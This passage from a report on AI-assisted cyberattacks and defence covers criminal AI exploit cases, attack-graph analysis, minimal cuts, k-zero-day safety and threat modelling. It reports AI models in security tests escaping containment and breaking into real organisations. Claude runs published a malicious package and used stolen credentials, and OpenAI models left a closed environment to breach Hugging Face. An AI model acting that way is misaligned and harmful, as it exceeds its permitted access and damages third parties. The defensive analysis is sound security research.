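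AI companies can reply that their strongest models have safeguards that free frameworks and open-weight models lack. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the break-ins its models carried out in tests (described below). Open-weight models also remain weaker on the hardest ranges. By the arithmetic above, an attacker using a somewhat weaker model could lose most of the chance of completing a long chain.

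Zhuo and colleagues expect this protection to be temporary. Attackers can cheaply retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing, and the developer can't update copies people have already downloaded. Attackers can therefore obtain capable agents, but it is less clear how often they get useful help from the best models.

### What attackers have done with AI

Google's tracker described a new kind of case in each of its May, September and November editions. Together, the cases are the best public evidence of how criminals use these tools.

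#### The zero-day of May 2026

Several criminal groups were planning to attack many organisations at once through a zero-day flaw in a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web. The flaw let a user bypass two-factor authentication, the second check many systems make after a password. Google was highly confident that the criminals had used an AI model to help find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit contained long, textbook-style explanatory comments and a severity score the model had made up. Google did not think the model was its own, Gemini.

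The flaw was a logic error in which a programmer had written an assumption about whom to trust into the code, contradicting the rule that everyone must pass the second check. Conventional testing tools tend to miss such contradictions because they look mainly for crashes and mishandled input. A language model can compare what the code does with what its author seems to have intended. Google added that models still struggle with the complicated access rules of large companies.

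The exploit required a valid password, so it would have been one step in an attack path that began with stolen credentials. Google believes its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered it too.

#### The credential theft reported in September

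The tracker's September edition covered an intrusion from the second quarter of the year. An attacker who seems to have wanted money broke into an organisation's cloud account, then built a group of agents there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the agents scanned other targets, collected credentials, fixed their own errors and switched between IP addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses. CyberInsider reports that the attacker built and launched the operation in less than six hours, and that it yielded thousands of credentials.

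A person chose the plan and wrote the instructions. The published accounts do not credit AI with the first break-in, and they mention no zero-day or exploit chain. Google said at the time that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets.

#### The exploit_agent framework

Two months later, the tracker's 16 November edition carried the subtitle *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Google's analysts had found an attacker's server that was accidentally exposed to the internet. It held a framework they called exploit_agent, which was connected to several leading commercial models and some locally run ones. According to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026), the framework continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, worked out which flaw the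 patch removed, wrote an exploit and ran it. The flaws were therefore n-days, meaning that patches for them already existed.

The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords and keeping control of web servers. One script removed control programs that rival attackers had left. The comments were in Russian, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many organisations the framework had broken into (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

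Accounts differ on how autonomous the attack was. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes AI running it with no person involved at any stage, but the words he quotes from Google cover only finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The Hill reports that Google placed the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. The narrower reading is safer, because the published accounts don't establish who ran the other scripts or decided what to steal.

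| Case | What AI did without a person | Were flaws chained? | Zero-days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day exploit, May | Nothing reported; it helped people find the flaw and write the exploit | No, but the attacker needed a valid password first | Yes |
| Credential theft, September | Scanned, collected credentials and fixed errors, following a person's instructions | Not reported | None reported |
| exploit_agent, November | Found flaws through patches, then wrote and ran the exploits | Not reported | No, n-days |

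None of these cases is known to involve an exploit chain. The closest is a campaign against PaperCut print-management servers. In late August, attackers had chained two zero-day flaws in these servers, and the accounts do not suggest that AI found the flaws. Riley reports that researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also used AI-written exploits hit hundreds of organisations. At one of them, the attackers took control of the whole Windows domain within minutes.

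Criminals have so far mostly used AI to make familiar attacks faster and more numerous. The evidence that agents can chain flaws without help comes from tests, including one during which OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face.

### Attacks that need no zero-days

John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat team, told reporters that attackers still mostly go after "known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. One could therefore object that if a weak password is enough to get in, few attackers will bother with elaborate chains, and a model's ability to build them hardly matters.

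Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) provides an accidental test of this question. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for cases in which a model had reached the internet. It found that in six runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of text in a simulated network, and their instructions said that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the tests.

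The models got in through basic faults such as weak passwords and pages that required no login. They did not find or use any complex vulnerabilities.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that checks new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network.
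- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, partly with credentials it had found on an exposed page.

These incidents confirm that an agent doesn't need a zero-day to break into a real organisation. They don't show that autonomy is unimportant, because the agents often went on to combine several ordinary weaknesses into an attack path. Simple programs have long scanned thousands of machines for known faults, but they usually can't work out what a stolen credential opens and what to do next. Mythos 5 worked that out at a company it hadn't known about when it published the package.

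The objection does change which chains deserve the most attention. Most companies are probably in more danger from a chain that combines a reused password, an exposed page and an account with too many rights than from impressive three- and four-flaw chains like those against Chrome.

In most of the 141,006 runs, the model had no reason to look beyond the simulation, so the six runs can't be used to calculate a success rate for attacks on real companies. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. The account is Anthropic's own, but the company has since agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the records and to employees for an independent investigation.

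### Minor flaws left in place

Anthropic had reached two affected organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed the break-in. Their weaknesses had stayed in place until a model happened to find them. Defenders leave such weaknesses partly by choice, because they can't repair everything at once. Zhuo and colleagues worry most about niche web services and the small computers built into other equipment, which often have hardly anyone to maintain them. An intruder who gets into one of these can move on to more sensitive systems.

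Attackers only ever exploit a small share of flaws, so deferring repairs looks sensible. If agents were making minor flaws more useful, one might expect that share to rise, but VulnCheck's figure has barely changed in a year when attackers quickly adopted AI tools.

That is a fair point against claims that every minor flaw has become dangerous. But the number of exploited flaws has about doubled along with the total, so a company that repairs as many flaws as it did last year is falling behind. The figure also covers only vulnerabilities with a CVE entry, which excludes the weak passwords and excessive permissions that Anthropic's models and the Hugging Face intruders relied on. And a low average doesn't help defenders find exceptions such as the middle flaw in the Ivanti chain.

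### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders have some advantages that attackers can't easily copy. A software maker has its own source code, and a company's administrators can list every machine and permission, which an intruder has to discover one by one. AI companies can also give defenders a new model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Most importantly, defenders can change the system, for example by withdrawing a permission or separating two networks, and the attacker cannot stop them.

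Google uses AI agents to find and fix software flaws, and AISI's staff have used models to check their own research platform. Markovic quotes Google's judgement that attackers' current tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, although Google expects the tools to become stealthier.

But attackers need only one path. Suppose a network has ten separate paths to its customer database, and the defender has a 95 percent chance of closing each. The chance of closing all ten is only about 60 percent. The probabilities multiply against the defender, who must close every path, just as they multiply against an attacker, who must succeed at every step of one path. This calculation exaggerates the defender's difficulty when several paths share a step, because fixing that step closes all of them.

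Attackers can also act immediately on what they find, while a defender has to write a repair, test that it breaks nothing, and get it installed, perhaps on thousands of machines that belong to other people. exploit_agent took advantage of these delays and used the defenders' own patches as its source of information. Any advantage from early access to a model is also short-lived, as XBOW showed by building its Chrome chain with a public one.

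Some safeguards slow defenders more than attackers. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, cites the filters that blocked Hugging Face's investigators. Defenders must also sort through many useless exploits. After two flaws in the PHP programming language became public in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, according to Otto. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them.

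The balance therefore depends on how quickly fixes reach the machines. Google can use AI to find a flaw in Chrome, fix it and update most users automatically, so defenders may well come out ahead. A hospital with old equipment and two administrators gets little benefit from a model that finds flaws faster than the administrators can fix them, while its attackers benefit immediately. The fifth premise will probably hold for organisations like the hospital for some years, but it is doubtful as a general rule.

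#### Teaching agents to hack

Zhuo and colleagues accept that attackers gain first and conclude that defenders must build attacking agents of their own. They argue that existing defensive tools can find vulnerabilities but are poor at predicting how an attacker would use them. They propose creating tests that cover every stage of an attack, including chaining, and training agents to attack in cyber ranges. The strongest agents would stay inside closed, audited ranges. Developers would turn what these agents found into patches, tests and training for purely defensive agents, and release only those.

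One objection the paper considers is that attackers will make little use of AI agents because intruders need quiet, dependable tools. The paper, published in February 2026, responded mostly with historical evidence that criminals adopted earlier automated tools while they were still unreliable, because they were cheap. Google has since reported direct evidence that attackers are adopting agents. Another objection was that progress in AI might stall, but the results on Zero Energy and the Chrome chains have made that harder to believe.

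The risk of misuse is a more serious problem for the proposal. Zhuo and colleagues concede that keeping expert hacking agents in responsible hands would be even harder than training them, and suggest strict limits on who may use them. They also require ranges with no route to the public internet. Anthropic believed its models were isolated in this way, but they had been breaking into real organisations since April before anyone noticed. OpenAI's models found their own way out of a closed environment. Two of the best-resourced AI developers failed to meet the paper's standard within months of each other, which counts against the proposal even if a supporter could blame the companies. Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system in which its models run.

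A well-contained attacking agent could examine only the copy of the network that its owners had built for it, so it would miss the path that uses the technician's saved password if the copy left that password out. Even if the agent found the path, someone would still have to decide which step to remove from the live network.

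## Calculating attack paths and where to cut them

When a person or an AI agent finds a path through a network, the defender has to choose which step to remove, and the best choice depends on every other path to the same target. An attack graph is a diagram or data structure that contains every attack path that can be derived from a description of a system. To build one, a defender needs facts about the system, rules for working out what new abilities an attacker can gain from those facts, and a target. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing) describes security testers who drew huge attack graphs by hand on whiteboards, which was impractical beyond about a hundred nodes (the points that a graph's lines connect). *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and others, 2002) describes a way to generate the graphs by computer.

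### Facts, rules and a target

The invented company introduced earlier, with findings A to D, had only one path to its customer records, so fixing any one of them was enough to block it. Now suppose an attacker has also stolen a programmer's password (E). The programmer can log in from home and run jobs under the build account, so the password gives the attacker that account's read access directly. The company's attack graph then has five rules.

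| What the attacker gains | What must be true |
|---|---|
| The help tool's name | Error messages on the public website show it (A) |
| The build account's reading rights | The attacker knows the name, the web server forwards requests, and the help tool asks for no login (B) |
| The build account's reading rights | The attacker has a working staff password (E) |
| The contents of the configuration store | The attacker has the build account's reading rights, and these cover the whole store (C) |
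| The customer records | The attacker has the store's contents, and they include a key that the database accepts from anywhere (D) |

The conditions within a row form an AND, because the attacker needs all of them. The two rows that give the build account's rights form an OR, because either is enough. If each letter means that the weakness is present, the attacker can reach the records when

D ∧ C ∧ ((A ∧ B) ∨ E)

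is true, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Multiplying this out gives (A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ D) ∨ (E ∧ C ∧ D). The two attack paths are therefore {A, B, C, D} and {E, C, D}.

The web server's forwarding has no letter because staff depend on it and the company doesn't plan to switch it off. The graph still has to include it as a fact. Otherwise, the rule for B would never apply, and the graph would omit the path from the website even though it still exists in the network.

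*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) described a tool that works this way. Scanners on each machine report its known flaws and settings, and administrators supply other facts, such as who has which account. MulVAL then applies its rules until nothing new follows. Under one rule, an attacker can run code with a program's rights if the program has a flaw that lets strangers take it over remotely and the attacker can send traffic to it. The first version had 24 rules. They cover general kinds of attack, so a newly published flaw can usually be added as a fact, without a new rule.

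Ou and his co-authors tried MulVAL on part of a real network with seven hundred users. The scanner found four flaws on the shared workstations. One let an outsider take over a workstation, and the administrators patched it. Only someone who already had access to the machine could exploit the other three. The administrators trusted all their users, so they could leave those three unpatched and avoid restarting machines in use.

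This avoided a lot of disruption, but it was safe only if no intruder got into the trusted accounts. An intruder with a stolen password could have used the three remaining flaws. The early rules also did not cover flaws that only leak or alter information, so they would have missed the path through A and B, where the attacker gains everything by reading information he shouldn't see.

### Whole states or single abilities

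Sheyner and his colleagues used an older method that builds the graph from states. Each node describes the whole network and everything the attacker has at that moment, and each line is one attack step that changes the state. The method uses a model checker, a program that tests whether a claim holds in every state a system can reach. If the claim is that an intruder never becomes administrator of the database machine, every sequence of steps that violates it is an attack. Jha and colleagues proved that their graph contains every successful attack in the model and no irrelevant states.

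A logical graph like MulVAL's has a node for each fact and each ability, and doesn't record the order in which the attacker gained them. At the invented company, the attacker can gain the name, the build account's rights, the store's contents and the customer records. The state graph needs eight nodes for these four things, because the attacker may or may not have learnt the name at each stage of the shorter path. Ten abilities that an attacker can gain in any order need ten nodes in a logical graph, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in a state graph.

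Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, used Sheyner's larger test to argue that state graphs were impractical. The test had only five machines and eight kinds of exploit, but the program ran for two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 lines. Each state consisted of 229 yes-or-no values, and their method needed at most 229 nodes for the same problem.

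State graphs can show some things that simpler logical graphs can't. In one example, Jha and colleagues included in each state whether an alarm had gone off. They found that if one particular attack was blocked, the intruder could still take over the database machine, but he would be detected. A graph that records only what the intruder can eventually gain would show no benefit from blocking that attack.

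### The assumption that attackers never lose anything

Logical graphs are small because they rely on an assumption called monotonicity, which is that an attacker never loses an ability once gained. In the notation used earlier, the set H of things the attacker has can only grow. The order of the steps therefore doesn't matter, and the software never has to recheck whether an earlier gain is still valid. It adds every ability that follows from the current facts, repeats this with the larger set, and stops when a round adds nothing.

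With N facts and M possible exploits, the work grows at most in proportion to N² × M. One example from Ammann and colleagues had 60 facts and 30 exploits, so N² × M is 108,000. By contrast, 60 yes-or-no facts allow 2⁶⁰ states, more than a billion billion, although an attacker could reach only a few of them.

The assumption is often false. An exploit may crash the service it attacks, or close the flaw behind it so that other attackers can't get in. Ammann and colleagues considered several such cases and thought most of them did not harm the calculation. For example, an attacker who has become administrator can usually restart a crashed service, and one who closes a flaw after getting in no longer needs it. They did not model an attacker who is caught and removed from the system.

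For a defender, the assumption errs in the safer direction. If real attackers sometimes lose abilities, the graph contains some paths that would fail in practice, but it doesn't lose any that would work. Repairs that close every path in the graph therefore also close every real path that the facts and rules cover, though some of those repairs will be unnecessary.

It also makes some good defences look worthless. A credential that expires after an hour, like the one that could have protected Hugging Face's workers, is treated as permanent. So is a password that an administrator changes halfway through an attack. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* proposed a compromise that can represent an attacker losing access and scales better than model checking. Most tools have kept the simple assumption, which is probably the right default for choosing repairs but a poor one for estimating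 the benefit of faster detection.

### Cutting every path

A cut is a set of repairs that together remove every known path to a target, so it must include a repair for at least one weakness on each path. To find the cuts for the invented company, we take one weakness from {A, B, C, D} and one from {E, C, D}. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to do this. Ten include C or D, either of which is enough by itself because it lies on both paths. The other two are A with E and B with E. The smallest cuts, meaning those where leaving out any repair would reopen a path, are therefore {C}, {D}, {A, E} and {B, E}.

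Repairing A alone doesn't protect the customer records, because the attacker can log in with the stolen password and continue through C and D. This is true whatever A's severity score, which was 5.3. Repairing C closes both paths, although C scored only 3.5, the lowest of the original four. D scored highest, at 5.7, so a company making repairs in order of score would have started with D, which is also enough to protect the records. That order would have worked only by luck, because the scores contain no information about the paths.

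The cheapest cut may not be the one with the fewest repairs. Suppose the company estimates the following hours of work.

| Cut | Repairs | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| {C} | Restrict the build account to the settings it needs, and test every program that uses it | 40 |
| {D} | Replace the database key, and accept the new one only from approved machines | 24 |
| {A, E} | Remove machine names from error messages, and change the stolen password | 1 + 1 = 2 |
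| {B, E} | Require a login for the help tool, and change the stolen password | 8 + 1 = 9 |

Repairing A and E takes only two hours, and the company should do it today. But the fix won't last, because the next stolen password would recreate E, and an attacker might guess the help tool's name. Repairing D takes twelve times as long, but it also blocks any new route that depends on the key, including routes the company hasn't discovered. A calculation that compares only today's repair times leaves out this added protection.

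Researchers disagree about whether to cut a path early or late, largely because they measure different things. *Integrating Network and Attack Graphs for Service-Centric Impact Analysis* (2025) adds up the expected harm along each path and finds that early repairs reduce it most, because an intruder stopped at the first machine can't damage the others. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) models a game in which a defender spot-checks points on an attack path to protect one asset. On a given path, the best point to check is the one closest to the asset, because an intruder may already have passed the earlier ones. A company with one overwhelmingly valuable database should therefore start near it, while early repairs are more attractive where every machine matters.

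### Why the best cut is hard to find

With five weaknesses, there are only 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of repairs, and a person can check them all. With 50, there are about 1.1 million billion. Jha and colleagues showed that finding the smallest set of attacks to remove is NP-complete in general. This means that a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve a large family of other hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Finding the cheapest set is at least as hard, because the smallest set is the cheapest one when all repairs cost the same.

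Finding the fewest places to cut every attack path is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which is to choose the fewest items that include at least one from each of several lists. Here, each attack path is a list. Attack graphs make this harder because even a small graph can contain an enormous number of paths. A graph with 20 places where the attacker can either use an extra attack or skip it has 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million.

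Checking a proposed cut is much easier. The software deletes the attacks that the repairs would prevent and checks whether any route to the target remains. In a state graph, this takes time proportional to the graph's size. An administrator can therefore test a plan quickly even when no program can prove that it is the cheapest.

#### Greedy choices and other shortcuts

Jha and colleagues proposed a greedy method. It chooses the attack whose removal breaks the most paths, deletes those paths, and repeats until none remain. Paths that use the same attacks in a different order count as one. At the invented company, the method would choose C or D and stop.

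The greedy method can select more repairs than necessary. Suppose there are six paths. Step Y lies on three of them, step Z lies on the other three, and step X lies on two of Y's paths and two of Z's. The method selects X first because this breaks four paths. One path through Y and one through Z remain, so it must also select Y and Z, although those two alone would have broken all six.

If no attack lies on more than d paths, the greedy set is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d times as large as the smallest possible set. This factor is 1.5 for d = 2 and about 7.5 for d = 1,000. In the second case, if ten repairs would be enough, the greedy set is only guaranteed to need no more than about 75, which is little help to a company that can make only ten. Real results are often much better than the guarantee.

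The method identifies attacks to remove, but administrators have to carry out the measures that stop them. One measure may stop several attacks, as when a new firewall rule separates two groups of machines, and one attack may have several possible remedies. Choosing the fewest measures is a second hitting-set problem, which Jha and colleagues suggest approximating too.

Another approach is to calculate every minimal cut and let people choose among them. *Methods for Path Set Attribute Calculation in Network Systems* (2026) compares two ways to do this on a random network of 96 points and 322 connections. One generates all the combinations and discards the redundant ones, as in the twelve pairs above. The other narrows the search as it goes and, by the paper's estimate, scales much better. In a small set of trials, the number of cuts predicted the running time better than the estimate based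 on the paths did. A network with many alternative cuts therefore gives the defender more choice but takes a long time to analyse.

A cut that blocks an attack path can still be useless if it stops people from working. *SPEAR* (2025) describes a planning tool that looks for changes that break attack paths to a machine but keep it accessible to the systems that need it. In the paper's example, the tool found 21 sets of attack paths to an administration server and offered the administrator several ways to disrupt them. The administrator makes the final choice, which is sensible because it can depend on information the tool doesn't have, such as the accounts department needing a connection until it closes its books on Friday.

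### Counting unknown flaws

All of these calculations start from known weaknesses. An attacker with a zero-day can use a step that isn't in the graph, and cutting every known path won't stop that attacker. In 2005, Ou and colleagues partly addressed this by adding a hypothetical flaw to each program in turn, or to each pair of programs, and using MulVAL to check whether the network was still safe. For 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software, this took 12 seconds with one hypothetical flaw and 273 seconds with two.

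Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) turned this kind of question into a measure called k-zero-day safety. They noted that many people considered the risk from unknown flaws impossible to measure, and proposed counting how many an attacker would need. For a target a,

k(a) = the smallest number of distinct unknown flaws in any sequence of attacks that reaches a.

This count excludes known flaws, so k is 0 if an attacker can reach the target without any zero-day. At the invented company, k is 0 until the company closes both paths. If it repairs A to E but a single unknown flaw in the cloud service would expose the database, k is 1.

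As a second barrier, the company now encrypts the customer records before they reach the cloud and keeps the decryption key in a separate device from another manufacturer. If the two products have no flaw in common and there is no other route, an attacker needs one unknown flaw in each, and k rises to 2. But if a nightly backup puts unencrypted copies of the records in the same cloud service, k is still 1. The measure depends on the easiest route, so strengthening any other route doesn't change it.

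*k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) counts a flaw only once, however often the attacker uses it. In its example, two machines run the same remote-login program. An outsider can connect only to the first machine, and the second holds the target. One unknown flaw in the program would open both, so k is 1. If the administrator stops outsiders from connecting to the login program on the first machine, every route needs two different flaws. An ordinary attack graph would look the same for both arrangements, since neither has a known path.

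In another example, an attacker needed two zero-days to take over a server (k = 2), and the owner wanted to add a backup. Depending on its position in the network, the backup raised k to 3, left it at 2 or lowered it to 1. It lowered k when the firewall had to allow a new connection from the backup to the original, because this gave the attacker an easier way in.

Calculating k exactly is also NP-hard. Checking whether k reaches a small fixed number, such as 3, is feasible for larger networks, and that is often all an administrator needs to know. The original method also assumes that someone has already generated the complete attack graph, a difficulty that Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues pointed out in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*.

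#### What k leaves out

The measure treats all unknown flaws as equally hard to find. Wang and colleagues did this deliberately, since nobody knows the details of an unknown flaw. But some products are known to be better tested than others. Google pays large rewards for exploits against Chrome and repairs it constantly, while a small firm's document viewer may never have had a security review. A network protected by two such viewers has the same k as one protected by two separate, heavily tested barriers, but is clearly easier to break into.

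Shared software is another problem. The second barrier at the invented company adds a separate obstacle only if its flaws are independent of the cloud service's. Two products with different names may contain the same library, and a flaw in it could let an attacker through both. Someone has to tell the program which products share components, but few customers can check which components are in the products they buy.

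Using different products helps only in some parts of a network. *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources* (2018), a paper on industrial networks, argues that similar products let one zero-day spread faster and calculates where to vary them. But if an attacker needs to take over only one of three web servers, running different software on each doesn't raise k. It may even help the attacker, who can then choose the weakest of the three. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) likewise found conditions under which diversity raises security, lowers it or makes no difference.

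Stolen passwords aren't unknown flaws, so they don't count towards k. If someone steals the login of the administrator who can decrypt the customer records, k falls from 2 to 0 without any change to the software. Wang and colleagues let the modeller assume that an attacker already has certain accounts, but warn that assuming this everywhere makes the result trivial, since every network then looks unsafe.

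#### Cheaper discovery

How much protection a given k provides depends on how easily attackers can obtain zero-days. If an attacker has probability q of having a usable unknown flaw in any one product, independently of the others, the chance of having flaws in k particular products is qᵏ.

| Chance of a flaw in each product | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
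| 10 percent | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

If AI raises q from 1 to 10 percent, a network with k = 2 is only as safe as one with k = 1 was before, and it would need k = 4 to be as safe as it was. Wang and colleagues made the general point that more available zero-days would call for a larger k. They also cited Stuxnet's four zero-days as evidence that a determined attacker may have several at once. Having several probably required a state in 2010, but XBOW built its three-flaw Chrome chain in six days.

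q may not have risen for every product, since software makers use the same models to remove flaws. But the chances of finding a flaw in each product are likely to become less independent, because a model that learns to spot one kind of mistake can look for it in every product an organisation uses. An attacker who finds one flaw is then more likely to find the next. The measure therefore works best for comparing two designs of the same network at the same time, and a rule such as "k must be at least 2" needs regular review.

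### Putting probabilities on the graph

Cuts and k treat each step as either possible or impossible. A defender who can't afford a complete cut may prefer to know how likely each path is. Let a to e be the probabilities that the steps A to E work, and assume that they are independent. The chance that an attacker reaches the customer records is

P = c × d × (1 − (1 − a × b) × (1 − e)).

The last factor is the chance that at least one of the two routes to the build account works. With a = 0.9, b = 0.8, c = 0.9, d = 0.9 and e = 0.3, P is about 0.65. Calculating the two complete paths separately, at 0.58 and 0.24, and combining them as if they were independent gives 0.68, which is too high because both paths fail together if C or D fails. This error can be much bigger in a large graph, where thousands of paths overlap.

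The earlier result about A also depends on the probabilities. If the attacker is certain to have the password (e = 1), P is 0.81 whether or not the company repairs A. If the chance is only 30 percent, repairing A reduces P from 0.65 to 0.24. A cut protects against the worst case, but a defender who thinks the worst case unlikely can gain a lot from an incomplete repair, provided the 30 percent estimate is sound.

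Such estimates are hard to make because organisations seldom publish failed attacks, so nobody knows how many attempts fail for each one that succeeds. Jha and colleagues noted that there may be no data for new flaws. Their method therefore works with probabilities for only some steps and treats the others as possible but of unknown likelihood.

Many researchers use numbers from public scoring systems. *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (2026), a case study of a Siemens design for water-treatment plants, derives preconditions from CVSS ratings and takes exploitation probabilities from EPSS. Using these scores makes the calculation easy to automate. However, EPSS predicts exploitation attempts anywhere in the world, not whether an attacker inside a particular plant would succeed, so multiplying EPSS scores along a path gives a precise-looking number with no clear meaning. EPSS also has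 no scores for stolen passwords or badly placed keys.

The probabilities also depend on the attacker's tools, which are changing quickly. Estimates of each step's likelihood based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy range would have been badly wrong once GPT-6 Astra attempted it. Exact percentages would overstate what is known, so it is better to use rough categories and test them with both optimistic and pessimistic values. If D is the best repair across the whole range of values, the company can choose it without knowing the true probabilities.

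### Scale and accuracy

Computers can now handle fairly large networks. On an ordinary computer of 2005, MulVAL analysed 200 machines in 0.22 seconds, 1,000 in 3.85 and 2,000 in 15.8, although the test networks consisted of many similar machines. Doubling the network from 1,000 to 2,000 machines roughly quadrupled the time. Ou and colleagues suggested treating identical machines in the same position as one, so a network of 12,000 might need only a dozen entries. In *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, Li (2025) spreads the work for more detailed models across many computers. He observes that even the simplified graphs do not fully solve the problem of scale.

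Keeping a graph up to date is a separate problem. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) notes that most systems still produce their graphs and rules in batches, and that researchers have paid little attention to how long a rule takes to arrive after a flaw is announced. Attackers exploited the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of its publication, so a company that rebuilds its graph every month could have missed the whole attack.

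The most serious doubts are about accuracy. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared MulVAL's results with real attacks by people. They set up simulated networks for eight fictitious organisations, with 199 machines in total, and scanned them for flaws. In November 2012 two teams of Swedish security specialists attacked the networks for two days, using only public tools and known exploits. The table shows which machines the teams gained full control of.

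| MulVAL's result for full control | Machines | Taken over | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 | 8 percent |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 | 29 percent |

The attackers were more than three times as likely to take over a machine that the graph showed as safe. The teams did not take over 74 machines that MulVAL marked as possible targets, but this is weak evidence against it because they might have succeeded with more time. The 34 attacks that worked even though MulVAL showed them as impossible are much stronger evidence.

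In all 34 cases, the attackers used a flaw that the scanner had missed. When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws, MulVAL still predicted full control of only 7 of the 34 machines, because it assumed that remotely exploitable flaws give an attacker only an ordinary user's rights, when these flaws gave complete control. After they corrected both errors, it predicted all 40 successful attacks, so the logic was not at fault. A company would use the scanner and attack graphs together, so the result is relevant even if one could call this a test of the scanner and not of attack graphs.

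The test was limited because it used one tool and one scanner more than a decade ago, and some of the machines had not been updated for almost ten years. But old, well-known flaws should have been the easiest for a scanner to find. The graph contained 495,360 paths for fewer than two hundred machines, too many for anyone to check by eye.

Newer tools haven't clearly solved this. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026), one of a growing number of attempts to have AI fill in the graph, reports a method that is fast but covers too few vulnerabilities and produces too many false paths to be reliable alone.

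A single missing fact can change which repair looks best. If the invented company doesn't know about the stolen password, its graph contains only the path {A, B, C, D}, and any one of the four repairs looks sufficient. Fixing A is quickest, at one hour, so the company would clean up its error messages. The graph would then show no path to the customer records, but the attacker could still log in as the programmer and copy them.

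## AI-led threat modelling

The invented company's attack graph produced the wrong repair recommendation because nobody had added the stolen password to it. Someone has to collect such facts, notice how they connect and keep them up to date. Security teams have long done this by hand, and AI models now do parts of it.

### How people model threats

Adam Shostack, who wrote a standard textbook on threat modelling, says on the Shostack + Friends Blog that the work should start from his Four Question Framework: What are we working on? What can go wrong? What are we going to do about it? Did we do a good job?

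The team behind Fernfile, the document-sharing product, would begin by drawing a data flow diagram with boxes for the client's browser, the web server and the document store, arrows for the data that moves between them, and lines for the trust boundaries the arrows cross. The team would then ask what an attacker could do at each arrow. If someone had asked whether every page checks who owns a document, the team could have found Fernfile's flaw before release. They would then have added the missing check and tested it on a few little-used pages.

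Working out what can go wrong takes imagination, and checklists such as STRIDE can help. STRIDE lists six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (changing data), repudiation (denying an action that nobody can then prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team checks each part of its diagram for all six. Fernfile's flaw is an example of information disclosure.

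An attack tree, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier introduced in 1999, has the attacker's goal as its root and the ways to reach it as branches, with the same ANDs and ORs as in an attack graph. The formula for the invented company, D ∧ C ∧ ((A ∧ B) ∨ E), is an attack tree written on one line. People usually write a tree from the goal down, using whatever they can think of, whereas software derives an attack graph from recorded facts.

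MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of techniques used in real attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit, sorts them under 14 tactics, which run from reconnaissance to the final damage. The catalogue gives different teams the same name for the same behaviour, and it lists ways to detect and prevent many of the techniques.

This work takes time, and the people who do it have little to spare. Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ThreatForest* that a single cloud application may use dozens of services, each with its own access rules. They cite industry surveys in which organisations either skip threat modelling or do it only for their most critical systems.

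A finished model also goes out of date quickly. Suppose the dairy with the bottling plant models its ordering website in March. In April a programmer gives the nightly order program permission to change prices as well as read orders, and nobody updates the model. It now understates what a thief could do with the program's key.

Manual models also tend to stop at the edge of a team's responsibility. The website team draws the office as a single box labelled "office network" because it doesn't know what is inside, and the office team does the same with the cloud. As a result, both teams leave out the key on the office computer, which belongs in both diagrams.

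### From records to tested paths

An AI-led process would cover the same questions but work from the systems' own records. The steps below combine methods that different teams have tried separately.

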